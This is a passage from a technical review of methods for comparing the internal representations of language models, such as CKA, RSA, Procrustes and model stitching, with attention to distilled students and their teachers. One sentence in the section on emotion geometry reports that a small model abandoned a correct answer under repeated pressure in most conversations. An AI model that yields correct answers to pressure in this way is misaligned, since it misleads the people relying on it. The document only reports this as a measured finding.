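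These maps require every model to answer the same queries. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement by also comparing answers to similar queries, giving more weight to query pairs that are more alike. In a test on 93 models and 18 tasks, its method had an error of 0.137 with one answered query per task, compared with 0.171 for the earlier maps. With eight queries, both had errors of about 0.11, while averaging the marks had a lower error of 0.092. Neither study ranks several students of one teacher.

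### Close in answers, far apart inside

The answer map measures behaviour, so two students that gave identical answers would share one point on it, however differently their hidden states were arranged. The map can also separate models with identical weights. In one experiment by Acharyya and colleagues, the 50 "models" were all the same LLaMA-3-8B-Chat network, each with a different sentence about the statistician Ronald Fisher placed before the questions, and their answers put them at different points.

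This makes the answer map less useful for choosing the student whose internals are most like the teacher's. A short distance between student and teacher helps check whether distillation worked, but it is weak evidence that their hidden states are similar. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) therefore treats behaviour and hidden states as two separate geometries and measures how many of each word's nearest neighbours they share.

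When hidden states are available, a developer can compute both kinds of distance for the same students. If a student is close to the teacher in its answers but far from it by the data-kernel distance, it may be a good replacement for the teacher in use but a poor model to study in its place.

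## Tests of the measures against known answers

Researchers test similarity measures on sets of models for which they can justify an expected answer in advance, and check whether each measure recovers it. They need these tests because no independent scale of similarity can settle which measure is right when two measures rank the same student models differently. Models can differ in accuracy, robustness, training data or the input features they rely on, and a measure may respond to only some of these differences.

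### Two kinds of answer key

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to get a known answer. One, grounding by design, is to train groups of models to differ, for example five models on correct labels and five on random ones. A measure should then score two models from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. This test works only if the training changed the representations as intended.

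Grounding by prediction tests whether a measure rates two models' representations as less similar when their outputs differ more. The test requires no assumption about how training affected the models, but their outputs may differ only because their final classifiers do.

The known answer used in a test affects which measure looks best. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well measures separate families of models, using d-prime, the difference between average within-family and between-family scores divided by their spread. RSA scored highest at 3.95, followed by Procrustes at 3.03 and linear regression at 2.02. A high score is useful if the aim is to tell architectures apart. But a student model may have learned much the same representation as its teacher despite having a different architecture, and a measure that reacts strongly to architecture could then be misleading.

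### Deleting directions and changing seeds

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) reported an influential early set of tests. It compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a version of CCA that gives more weight to the shared directions that account for more of the representation. Each measure was tested for sensitivity, meaning that it responds to changes that affect what a model can do, and specificity, meaning that it ignores changes that don't.

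The specificity test used pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed, and compared every layer of one with every layer of both. Layer 7 of one model should resemble layer 7 of the other. PWCCA placed these two layers further apart than layer 7 and any other layer of its own network. CKA did much better, and distinguished the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes fell in between, separating layers once they were four or five apart.

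The sensitivity test deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and trained a linear probe to distinguish positive from negative film reviews using the remaining components. With all the components, the probe was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A change counted as detectable once the measured distance between the damaged and original representations exceeded the distance between those of two networks with different random seeds.

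| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA failed to detect the loss of most of the information the probe could use because it gives extra weight to dominant directions. Suppose a representation has two directions, with singular values of 10 and 1, and we delete the smaller one. CKA between the original and the altered copy is 0.99995, while the scaled Procrustes similarity is 0.995, so the drop from 1 is a hundred times larger for Procrustes. PWCCA, by contrast, gives too much weight to minor directions, which vary a lot from seed to seed.

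Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a score. They took the most accurate model or layer in a set as the reference, measured how far every other one was from it in accuracy and in representation, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. The language results include these:

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
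| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes did well mainly because it was consistent. It came first in one of the six language tests and second in the other five, and its average of 0.58 was only slightly above CKA's 0.56 and PWCCA's 0.54. In the image tests, CKA and Procrustes performed about equally well. These results support reporting Procrustes alongside CKA, but they are only weak evidence for replacing CKA with it.

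### A hundred models that looked alike

The models in the third row of the table come from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. The models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test data (the MNLI dataset). But their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on examples where they had to recognise, for instance, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

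The ordinary test scores gave no reason to prefer one of these models to another. Yet all three measures tracked differences in the models' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences, even though Ding and colleagues computed the similarity scores from ordinary MNLI sentences. PWCCA tracked these differences best and CKA worst. So some of the sensitivity to random seeds that had counted against PWCCA in the first test reflected real differences in behaviour.

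Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, used CKA to find where in the network the difference arises. Using ordinary MNLI data again, they compared all 190 pairs of models drawn from the ten that did best on sentences with misleading word overlap and the ten that did worst. CKA scores did not depend on whether two models came from the same group until roughly the last quarter of the network. Brown and colleagues conclude that all the models build similar general features in the early layers and that their good or bad strategies emerge near the end of the network.

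They write that CKA is higher between the groups than within them, which would make models from opposite groups more alike than models from the same group. This looks like a mistake. In a separate experiment, they joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. Accuracy fell substantially only when the models came from opposite groups and the join was at a late layer, which supports their conclusion.

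This is encouraging for distillation, because comparing hidden states on familiar text revealed a difference that test accuracy did not show. But Brown and colleagues chose the two extremes in advance and did not try to sort the models by CKA alone. All 100 models also started from the same pretrained weights. When Ding and colleagues varied the pretraining seed as well, the correlations in the last two rows of their table were at most 0.24. They suggest that accuracy may have varied too little on those tests, or that two sources of randomness are harder to untangle than one. Students that start from random weights are closer to this harder case.

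### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde and colleagues extended this work to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets, covering language, images and graphs. The language models were BERT, a smaller relative named ALBERT, and SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned all three on film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) and on MNLI. The benchmark has six tests:

- Accuracy difference: do pairs of models with a larger gap in accuracy score as less similar?
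- Output difference: do pairs whose predictions differ more, input by input, score as less similar?
- Random labels: can the measure separate models trained on correct labels from models that had to memorise random ones?
- Shortcuts: can it separate models by how far their training data contained an artificial clue to the answer?
- Augmentation: can it separate models by how heavily the training text was scrambled with synonyms, deletions and swaps?
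- Layer order: within one model, do layers that are further apart score as less similar?

The first two tests are by prediction and use the 45 pairs formed by ten models that differ only in their random seed. The other four tests are by design. The table gives results for five measures on BERT and film reviews. The scores for random labels, shortcuts and augmentation are areas under a precision-recall curve, which reach 1 if every pair from the same group scores above every pair from different groups. The other scores are rank correlations, with the sign set so that higher is better.

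| Test | CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Neighbour overlap | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Output difference | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.54 | −0.32 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Layer order | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

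No measure does best on every test. PWCCA orders the layers perfectly but ranks last on every other test. Neighbour overlap is best at detecting shortcuts but does poorly with random labels, where random guessing would score about 0.29 because 30 of the 105 pairs come from the same group. CKA ranks first overall on the language tests, but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation, a closely related measure that uses distances instead of dot products.

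That recommendation is a reasonable default, but the margins behind it are often small. With 45 pairs, a correlation must reach about 0.3 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and that threshold assumes the pairs are independent, even though each model appears in nine of them. A gap of 0.1 between two measures is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Some of the tests are also too easy to distinguish good measures from bad ones. For SmolLM2 trained on MNLI with random labels, 22 of the 24 measures scored a perfect 1.00, including one that compares only the length of each model's average vector.

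The method used to reduce each text to one vector can matter as much as the measure. For BERT and ALBERT, *ReSi* bases its main results on the vector of a special token that feeds the classifier, but it also reports results for vectors averaged over all tokens. On MNLI, averaging raised CKA's correlation with disagreement between BERT models from −0.01 to 0.33, but lowered it from 0.57 to 0.16 for ALBERT.

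### Comparing several layers at once

Most of these tests compare one layer with one layer. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combine several layers of each model before comparing them, using ideas from diffusion geometry, which studies the shape of a dataset through random walks between its points. They turn each layer's centred Gram matrix $\tilde K$ into a table of probabilities:

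$$P=\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\alpha\tilde K$$

The number $\alpha$ is small enough that no entry is negative, and each row adds up to 1, so entry $(i,j)$ can serve as the probability of stepping from input $i$ to input $j$. Steps between similar inputs are more likely. Computing CKA from $P$ gives the ordinary CKA score, because centring removes the constant and the scaling cancels.

The new step is to multiply the tables of several layers, so that the walk takes one step in each:

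$$P_L\cdots P_1=\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\alpha_L\cdots\alpha_1\,\tilde K_L\cdots\tilde K_1$$

The cross terms vanish because each row and column of a centred matrix sums to zero. Alternating-diffusion CKA (AD-CKA) is therefore equivalent to applying the CKA formula to the product of the layers' centred Gram matrices. This product strengthens relations between inputs that persist across layers and tends to weaken those found in only one layer. The two models can have different widths and depths, and their layers don't need to be matched to each other.

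On film reviews the method did well. AD-CKA's correlation with accuracy differences was the highest of any measure for both BERT and SmolLM2. For output differences in SmolLM2, the version built on distance correlation reached 0.74, against 0.57 for ordinary distance correlation. The fuller results are much less favourable. These are the correlations with accuracy differences for all three language models:

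| Model | Film reviews, CKA | Film reviews, AD-CKA | MNLI, CKA | MNLI, AD-CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| ALBERT | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

AD-CKA beat CKA in two of the six cases and lost in the other four. Khandait and Gerken also used different layers for different tests. For BERT, they used five layers spread over the network in the accuracy tests and only the last two in the output tests. They report that these selections worked best, so some of the gain may come from choosing layers to suit the benchmark. The same layers did not help on MNLI.

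Their result on Ding and colleagues' hardest test is more convincing because it uses all eight layers of the model. On antonyms, the correlation rose from 0.24 for the best earlier measure to 0.41 for theirs, and on numbers it rose from 0.12 to 0.20. But the earlier figures are averages over eight separate layers, so a single well-chosen layer might have narrowed the gap.

The method is also limited for deep models, because long products drift towards a table in which every step is equally likely. Khandait and Gerken therefore combine at most eight layers. Each extra factor also tends to give the dominant directions more weight. A comparison of a deep teacher with a shallow student should probably use the same number of layers from each.

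### What a test for distilled students would need

None of these benchmarks ranks students of different widths by their similarity to a teacher. ReSi's tests by prediction vary only the seed, its tests by design compare models of one architecture, and all but the layer-order test use the last layer. A test on models of equal width cannot detect a bias towards wider models. Ordinary CKA could therefore rank first for language models in ReSi and still favour the wider of two students only because of its width.

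Tests by prediction are also poorly suited to distilled students, because distillation makes their outputs similar. The interesting case is two students that give similar answers but differ internally, and an answer key based on output differences provides almost no information about them.

A better test would use models built so that the correct ranking is known in advance. Researchers could train a teacher to encode eight attributes of its input texts that don't affect its outputs, much as the bird classifier in Nielsen and colleagues' experiment encoded crest colour. They would then distil students at three widths, training them to keep none, four or all eight of the attributes while matching the teacher's outputs equally well. Five seeds for each combination would give 45 students. A measure should rate students that keep more attributes as closer to the teacher, whatever their width.

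This gives 675 pairs of students that kept different numbers of attributes. The student closer to the teacher is the narrower one in a third of the pairs and the wider one in another third, and in the rest the widths are equal. A measure that always rated wider models as closer would get every pair wrong in the first group and every pair right in the second, so the researchers should report the groups separately. They would also need to confirm with probes on fresh texts that each student had kept the intended attributes. Finally, they would need to vary how much of the teacher's variance the attributes account for, because CKA might fail only because the attributes accounted for too little of it, as it did when Ding and colleagues deleted minor components.

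## Similarity across released language models of different sizes

Until someone builds a benchmark like that, the closest evidence comes from released models. Few of these were distilled from one another, but comparing them still shows how much internal similarity comes from size, training data and family alone. The similarity between a distilled student and its teacher has to exceed that level before any of it can be attributed to distillation.

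### Four sizes of Pythia

EleutherAI released the Pythia models in 2023. They suit this purpose because all sizes learned from the same text and use the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. That year, Brown and colleagues compared the 6.9-billion-parameter model to those with 1, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. None of the four was distilled from another. The researchers used debiased CKA, so differences in width should not have inflated the scores. They treated each token position as a separate input and averaged the scores over 1,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

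The early layers of all three smaller models resembled those of the 6.9B model. Brown and colleagues suggest that early layers share the task of combining tokens into more useful units, such as the compound "birthday party". In the middle layers, the 1B and 1.4B models still resembled the 6.9B model, but the 2.8B model resembled none of the other three.

| Model | Layers | Width | Attention-head dimension | Middle layers like the 6.9B model's? |
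|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 256 | yes |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 128 | yes |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 80 | no |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 128 | – |

Of the three smaller models, the 2.8B model is the closest to the 6.9B model in parameters, width and depth, and it predicts text best, but its middle layers matched the 6.9B model's worst. Choosing a stand-in for the 6.9B model by size or prediction quality would therefore have given the worst match in those layers.

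Brown and colleagues hypothesize that an irregularity in its architecture is responsible. Its attention-head dimension, the length of the vectors each head uses to compare tokens, is 80, while the other models in the table have 128 or more. A mismatch in head dimension can't be the whole explanation, because the 1B model's heads are twice as large as the 6.9B model's and its middle layers still match. Unusually small heads might still have an effect, even if large ones don't. The difference could also be specific to this training run, since the study had only one model of each size. It may also be limited to a few dominant directions, since Brown and colleagues applied only CKA to these models.

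The agreement between early layers may also depend on the method. Wolfram and Schein measured neighbour overlap on the last token of each text in 24 models, none of them Pythia models, and found that early layers were no more alike than middle ones. Brown and colleagues compared individual token positions in models with a common tokeniser. An early hidden state still depends heavily on which token it belongs to, so their method was almost certain to show some early agreement.

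Wolfram and Schein found that layers at similar relative depths matched in every pair of models, with no exception like Pythia-2.8B. The p-values were at most 0.005, even after they allowed for the dependence between adjacent layers. They also found that later training can make two models differ on only some inputs. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar neighbours at every depth on web text, but their later layers were much less alike on instruction prompts. A student and teacher with different instruction tuning could show the same pattern.

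### Models of one size

Models of the same size can also differ greatly. In 2023, Klabunde and colleagues compared eleven models with about 7 billion parameters, scoring every pair with four measures. Two were scaled Procrustes distance and the Jaccard version of neighbour overlap. The third, aligned cosine similarity, rotates one model's vectors to fit the other's and then averages the cosine between the two vectors for each input. The fourth subtracts one model's table of cosine similarities from the other's and measures the size of the difference.

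The four measures are not interchangeable, even though all of them ignore rotation and overall scale. On commonsense questions, the average rank correlation between their orderings of the model pairs was only 0.35. Falcon was the outlier under Procrustes and Jaccard, while GPT-J and OPT were the outliers under the other two measures. On programming prompts, the average correlation was higher, at 0.65.

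Klabunde and colleagues suggest that a few dimensions with large values may dominate the cosine-based measures and hide differences in all the others. They also describe two further problems that affect any comparison of students:

- Procrustes distance and the difference between tables have no clear upper bound. If every pair gets about the same score, the models could be equally similar or equally dissimilar. Scores from shuffled inputs would help to tell these cases apart.
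- Both datasets had fewer inputs than the models had dimensions. The programming set, HumanEval, has only 164 prompts, so chance agreement may inflate the two measures that rotate one model's vectors to fit the other's.

The comparison on programming prompts also included two models that Meta had trained specifically on code. Only CodeLlama-Python was generally unlike the others, so extra training on code did not always make a model different from the rest.

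### Near and distant pairs of sentences

Wu and Khosla's broader survey, from October 2026, covers 16 models. Eight are encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which read a whole text at once. The rest are two sizes of GPT-2 and six more recent models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At least three of the 16 are distilled students: MiniLM-L12, and Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta trained partly on the outputs of larger Llama models. Wu and Khosla do not report results for these three separately.

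Its first question is whether models agree as well about similar sentences as about very different ones. Ordinary RSA can't answer this, because it combines all pairs in one correlation. Neighbourhood-weighted RSA gives each pair of inputs a weight $W_{ij}$:

$$\mathrm{NW\text{-}RSA}=\frac{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}^2}}$$

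Here $u_{ij}$ is the rank of the distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ among all pairs in the first model, and $v_{ij}$ is the corresponding rank in the second. The tildes mean that the weighted average has been subtracted. If every weight is 1, the formula gives ordinary RSA.

Wu and Khosla set the weights in two ways. The binary version gives a pair a weight of 1 if either input is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in either model, and 0 otherwise. The graded version lets the weight fall smoothly with distance:

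$$W_{ij}=\sqrt{e^{-D^A_{ij}/\tau}\,e^{-D^B_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $D^A$ and $D^B$ are the two models' distance tables, and a smaller $\tau$ puts more emphasis on close pairs.

Wu and Khosla used 10,000 sentences from each of two web collections and averaged the hidden states of each model's second-to-last layer. Over pairs of models, the binary score averaged about 0.10 with neighbourhoods of 50 sentences and 0.31 with neighbourhoods of 2,000. Ordinary RSA was about 0.53. They conclude that models arrange sentences similarly at a broad scale but much less similarly within small neighbourhoods.

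The gap between 0.10 and 0.53 is hard to interpret because the binary score for unrelated models (its null baseline) changes with $k$. When two models are unrelated, about half of the pairs are selected because they are close in the first model, and their ranks in the second are random. The reverse is true of the other half. A low rank in one model therefore tends to go with a higher rank in the other, which produces a negative correlation. In an illustrative calculation for very small neighbourhoods, this correlation is about −0.6, assuming that each input's nearest neighbours are also among the closest pairs overall.

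| Neighbourhood size | NW-RSA, average over model pairs | Approximate score for unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 10,000 | 0.10 | −0.6 |
| 2,000 of 10,000 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| all | 0.53 | 0 |

A score of 0.10 is thus well above chance, and the binary results don't establish that local agreement is weaker. The graded version is better evidence because its weight is the product of one factor from each model, so unrelated models still score about zero. It also gave lower scores when the weights favoured close pairs. Part of that drop may occur because close pairs cover a narrow range of distances, which tends to lower any correlation.

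### Sets of related sentences

Wu and Khosla also chose related sentences by their meaning or grammar instead of by their distance in the models. They had one language model write 150 groups of sentences for each of five types of relation, and had another check them. Each group had one starting sentence and 50 related sentences. They calculated ordinary RSA among the related sentences in each group and compared it with RSA among the starting sentences, which averaged 0.48.

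| What the sentences in a group share | Average RSA within groups |
|---|---|
| The same task or correct answer | 0.52 |
| The same meaning in different words | 0.50 |
| The same surrounding context | 0.46 |
| The same relation between different people or things | 0.44 |
| The same grammatical form with different content | 0.33 |

Models agreed about as well on which of 50 paraphrases were most alike as they did on unrelated sentences. This test avoids the selection effect in the binary score, because nobody used the models' distances to choose the sentences. The result gives some reason to doubt that agreement always weakens as inputs become more alike. Wu and Khosla point out that both results can hold, since sentences with the same meaning need not be nearest neighbours in a model.

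An RSA score can also be well above zero without any shared understanding of the text. When both models read the same lists of invented words in random order, the average RSA was 0.31. Real words in random order gave 0.38, and invented words in grammatical sentences gave 0.34. Natural sentences scored higher than all of these, but a large part of the agreement does not require meaning or grammar. A developer could run a student and its teacher on such lists to see how much of their similarity comes from features like spelling and length.

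### Changing the sentence for one model

Counterfactual RSA tests which changes to a sentence disturb the agreement. Let $g$ be a change such as removing a negation. The first model reads the original sentences and gives the usual distance table $D^A$. For the second model, the table contains the distances between original and changed sentences:

$$D^{B,g}_{ij}=d\big(f_B(x_i),\,f_B(g(x_j))\big)$$

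where $f_B(x)$ is the second model's vector for sentence $x$ and $d$ is the distance. The score is the rank correlation between $D^A$ and $D^{B,g}$, leaving out the entries where $i=j$. If $g$ changes nothing, this is ordinary RSA, so the drop from the ordinary score measures the effect of the change.

Wu and Khosla tested four kinds of change, using 750 sentence pairs for each. Changing the logical scope of a sentence, for example from "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" to "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor", barely changed the score. Reversing the order of two sentences and rearranging embedded clauses also had little effect. In a separate test, paraphrasing lowered the score only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the word order lowered it to 0.22.

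According to Wu and Khosla, the result on logical scope suggests that the shared geometry reflects logical meaning as well as words. Negation also changes the words, which could explain some of the drop. But they found that the drop was smallest in the first layer and grew through the middle of the network, so the change in words probably doesn't fully explain it.

A more basic limitation is that only the second model reads the changed sentences. If its hidden states change when a negation is removed, the score can fall even if the first model ignores negation. The experiment therefore shows that models are sensitive to negation, but not that they represent it in the same way. To test a distilled student, one could first use the teacher as both models, then use the student as the second. If removing negations lowered the score by 0.25 with the teacher as the second model but by only 0.05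 with the student, the student would probably have lost some of the teacher's sensitivity to negation.

### Levels within a pair and trends across pairs

Wu and Khosla's results are compatible with Gröger and colleagues' finding that agreement about neighbours rises with capability after calibration, because the two groups make different comparisons. Wu and Khosla compare near and distant inputs within the same pairs of models, while Gröger and colleagues measure how a score changes from less capable models to more capable ones. For example, a less capable pair might score 0.05 locally and 0.50 overall, and a more capable pair 0.15 and 0.50. Local agreement would then triple with capability but remain lower than overall agreement in both pairs.

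The scores also measure different things. Neighbour overlap ignores the order of the neighbours, while the neighbourhood-weighted score depends on how the models rank close pairs by distance.

Wu and Khosla's data could show whether larger models agree more, but all their published results, including those in the appendices, are averages over pairs of models. They repeat the experiments with other measures and at other depths, but they don't break the results down by model size. Their survey therefore gives no evidence about whether a 3B student is likely to resemble a 7B teacher more than a 1B student does.

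### Size and family

*From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) compares 27 embedding models on 11 search datasets and groups the results by model size. It describes the overall shape of each model's set of vectors with about 15 kinds of statistic, such as how tightly the vectors cluster and how many directions they use, rather than comparing the models input by input. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their scaled statistics.

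Models in the same size group were more alike than models in different groups, and those with under 0.5 billion parameters differed most from those with over 3 billion. But family mattered more than size, and models from the same family tended to be close even when their sizes differed. CKA gave a similar pattern.

The size effect may not be due to size itself. Larger models usually produce longer vectors, and some of the statistics depend directly on vector length. Rottach and colleagues attribute the gap between small and large models to their different transformer architectures. Shared ancestry also plays a part, since three of the seven models listed with more than 3 billion parameters are versions of Mistral 7B. The statistics also describe only overall shape, so two models could match on all of them while grouping texts differently.

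A smaller study of standard language models also found family more important than size. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) gave models passages describing 21 emotional states, including a neutral one, and averaged the hidden states for each. Jeong used RSA on these 21 vectors to measure whether two models placed the same emotions close together. Among five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Pairs with at least one model of 7 billion parameters or more averaged 0.84, and the other pairs averaged 0.83.

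The highest score, 0.92, was between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong treats them as two generations of one family, but they are also student and teacher. Meta made the 3B model by pruning the 8B one (removing parts of it), then training the result partly on the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The pair is therefore a rare case of a distilled student that scored closer to its teacher than any unrelated model did. We can't conclude that distillation caused the similarity, because the student also inherited some of the teacher's weights and uses the same tokeniser.

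Two models can have high agreement on 21 averaged vectors and still behave differently. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.81, but Qwen gave up a correct answer under repeated pressure in 80 per cent of conversations and Llama in 20 per cent. The method of obtaining the vectors sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. For Mistral 7B, the RSA score between vectors from passages the model read and vectors from text it wrote was only 0.09. In another test on text that Mistral wrote, storing the weights at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision reduced the agreement to 0.22. Researchers often run a large teacher at lower precision to save memory, so they should check that the lower precision does not account for its distance from the students.

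A very small model can also give unreliable similarity scores. The base version of Gemma-3 1B scored about 0.2 with every other model, including 0.19 with its own instruction-tuned version. Its hidden states for unrelated sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.997, and its later layers produced invalid numbers at 16-bit precision. A low score for a model like this could result from a numerical fault rather than a different way of representing emotions. Jeong recommends reporting the average cosine beside each similarity score.

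An informal test of six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters found a much larger gap between families. It compared nine layers from each model on 10,000 texts, using debiased CKA. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B had an average score of 0.61 over all pairs of layers and a maximum of 0.91. Four pairs from different families, drawn from Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia, averaged 0.05 to 0.11, with maxima of about 0.2. All of these scores were above chance. However, the test had only one pair from the same family, and those two models were distilled from the same larger Llama models. Their highest score also came from the first layer, where a shared tokeniser would make them alike.

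These cross-family scores are far below Jeong's, which use a different measure. Jeong also averages several passages for each emotion, which removes most of what is specific to a passage. Any competent model is likely to place "happy" closer to "grateful" than to "hostile", whereas comparing models on varied web text tests many more distinctions.

### What released models cannot separate

Surveys of released models can't isolate the effect of size, because models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too. Models from one developer tend to share a tokeniser, much of their training data, many design choices and sometimes weights, any of which could explain their similarity. Models from different families differ in all of these at once, and developers often don't publish enough about their training data to show how much of it two models share. Even in Pythia, where the data and tokeniser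 are constant, width, depth and prediction error all change with size.

Separating these causes would require models trained for the purpose. Researchers would need 36 models to cover every combination of three sizes, two datasets, two tokenisers and three random seeds, and could then compare models that differ in only one factor. A smaller experiment could test the effect of distillation. Researchers would train the student and a second model with the same architecture, starting weights, data and tokeniser, but would train the second without the teacher's outputs. If the student's similarity to the teacher were 0.88 and the second model's were 0.85, distillation would account for only 0.03 of the student's similarity.

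## Connecting two models and finding the features they share

Stitching feeds one model's hidden states into the later layers of another to test whether the second model can use them. The measures used in surveys of released models compare hidden states without testing this. Crosscoders learn a single list of features for both models and estimate how much each feature belongs to each model.

### How stitching works

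A stitched model starts as model A and finishes as model B. Researchers build and test one in five steps:

1. Choose a layer in each model and freeze all the weights of both.
2. Run text through A up to its chosen layer.
3. Convert each hidden state $h_A$ to B's width with an affine map $T(h_A)=h_AP+b$, where $P$ is a matrix and $b$ a constant vector.
4. Train only $P$ and $b$.
5. Feed converted hidden states from new text into B's remaining layers, measure the next-token loss, and subtract B's own loss.

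The result is the stitching penalty. If it is zero, B predicts as well from A's hidden states as from its own. *Model Stitching*, a study of image networks, extended the method to layers of different shapes.

*NinaXander* (2026), a study of connecting frozen models from different families, points out that even two models of equal width and depth usually need a map because they have no common axes. Models that start from the same weights can be an exception. Brown and colleagues joined their fine-tuned BERT models without a map, and one could try the same with GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2.

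Stitching tests whether A's representations contain information that B's later layers can use. CKA can be high when two models share only their dominant directions, even if B's later layers depend on a minor direction that A lacks. That missing direction would increase the stitching penalty. Differences that have no effect on B's predictions would not change it.

### Stitching in both directions

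Suppose a teacher's hidden states encode both the number and the tense of a verb, while a student's encode only the number. A linear map from teacher to student can discard the tense, but no linear map from student to teacher can recover it. If the teacher's later layers use tense, stitching the student into the teacher will therefore reduce performance more than stitching the teacher into the student.

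Brown and colleagues found an asymmetry of this kind between small language models with different activation functions, the formulas that neurons apply to their inputs. Some models used the common $\mathrm{GeLU}(x)\approx x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$, and others used $\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x)$, which shrinks small outputs and amplifies large ones to make individual neurons easier to interpret. The models had either 3 layers and 9.4 million parameters or 4 layers and 13 million. At every layer, feeding SoLU hidden states into a GeLU model gave a larger penalty than the reverse. Brown and colleagues suggest that GeLU representations may contain strictly more useful information, because SoLU reduces a layer's effective capacity.

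They also stitched each model to itself. The best map in that case is the identity, which has a penalty of zero, so any penalty comes from imperfect training of the map. SoLU models had lower penalties on this test than GeLU models. Stitching between SoLU and GeLU models gave a higher penalty in both directions than stitching GeLU to itself, so imperfect training can't fully explain the penalties. It could still explain part of the difference between the two directions, because they end in different models and GeLU models seem harder to stitch. None of these models was trained by distillation.

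### When a successful stitch misleads

A low penalty does not prove that two models represent the same things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) got working image classifiers by stitching in models trained on different tasks and different kinds of data, and even by stitching in clustered random noise.

If the noise forms ten clusters, one for each digit, and has at least nine dimensions, an affine map can generally send the ten cluster centres to any ten points. Training then only has to find ten points that the classifier's later layers label as the ten digits. The stitched model therefore classifies almost perfectly, even though the noise contains no information about the shapes of digits.

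How easily this happens depends on how researchers train the map. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) compares several training objectives. Training on the correct labels, or on B's output probabilities, can be too lenient, because the map may rely on quirks in B's later layers. Training the map to reproduce B's hidden states can be too strict, because it penalises errors that don't affect what those layers compute.

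Their remedy is to start from random noise and adjust it until A's hidden state is almost the same as for a real image. They then train the map on the adjusted noise, with B's responses to it as the target, and test the stitched model on real images. If A's hidden state leaves out a cue that B uses, B will respond differently to the noise and to the image, so the map is trained on the wrong targets and the test score drops. In their experiments, models that used different visual cues no longer looked misleadingly similar. The method would be harder to use on language models, because text consists of separate tokens and can't be adjusted by small amounts.

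*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests a simpler check, which is to stitch from a network with random weights and see how much the map learns by itself. When students have different widths, each needs a random network of its own size as a control, because a wider student gets a more flexible map. A map into a teacher of width 4,096 has about 4.2 million entries for a student of width 1,024 and 8.4 million for one of width 2,048. The paper also proves that the agreement between two models' kernels (tables of similarity such as the Gram matrix) bounds the stitching error.

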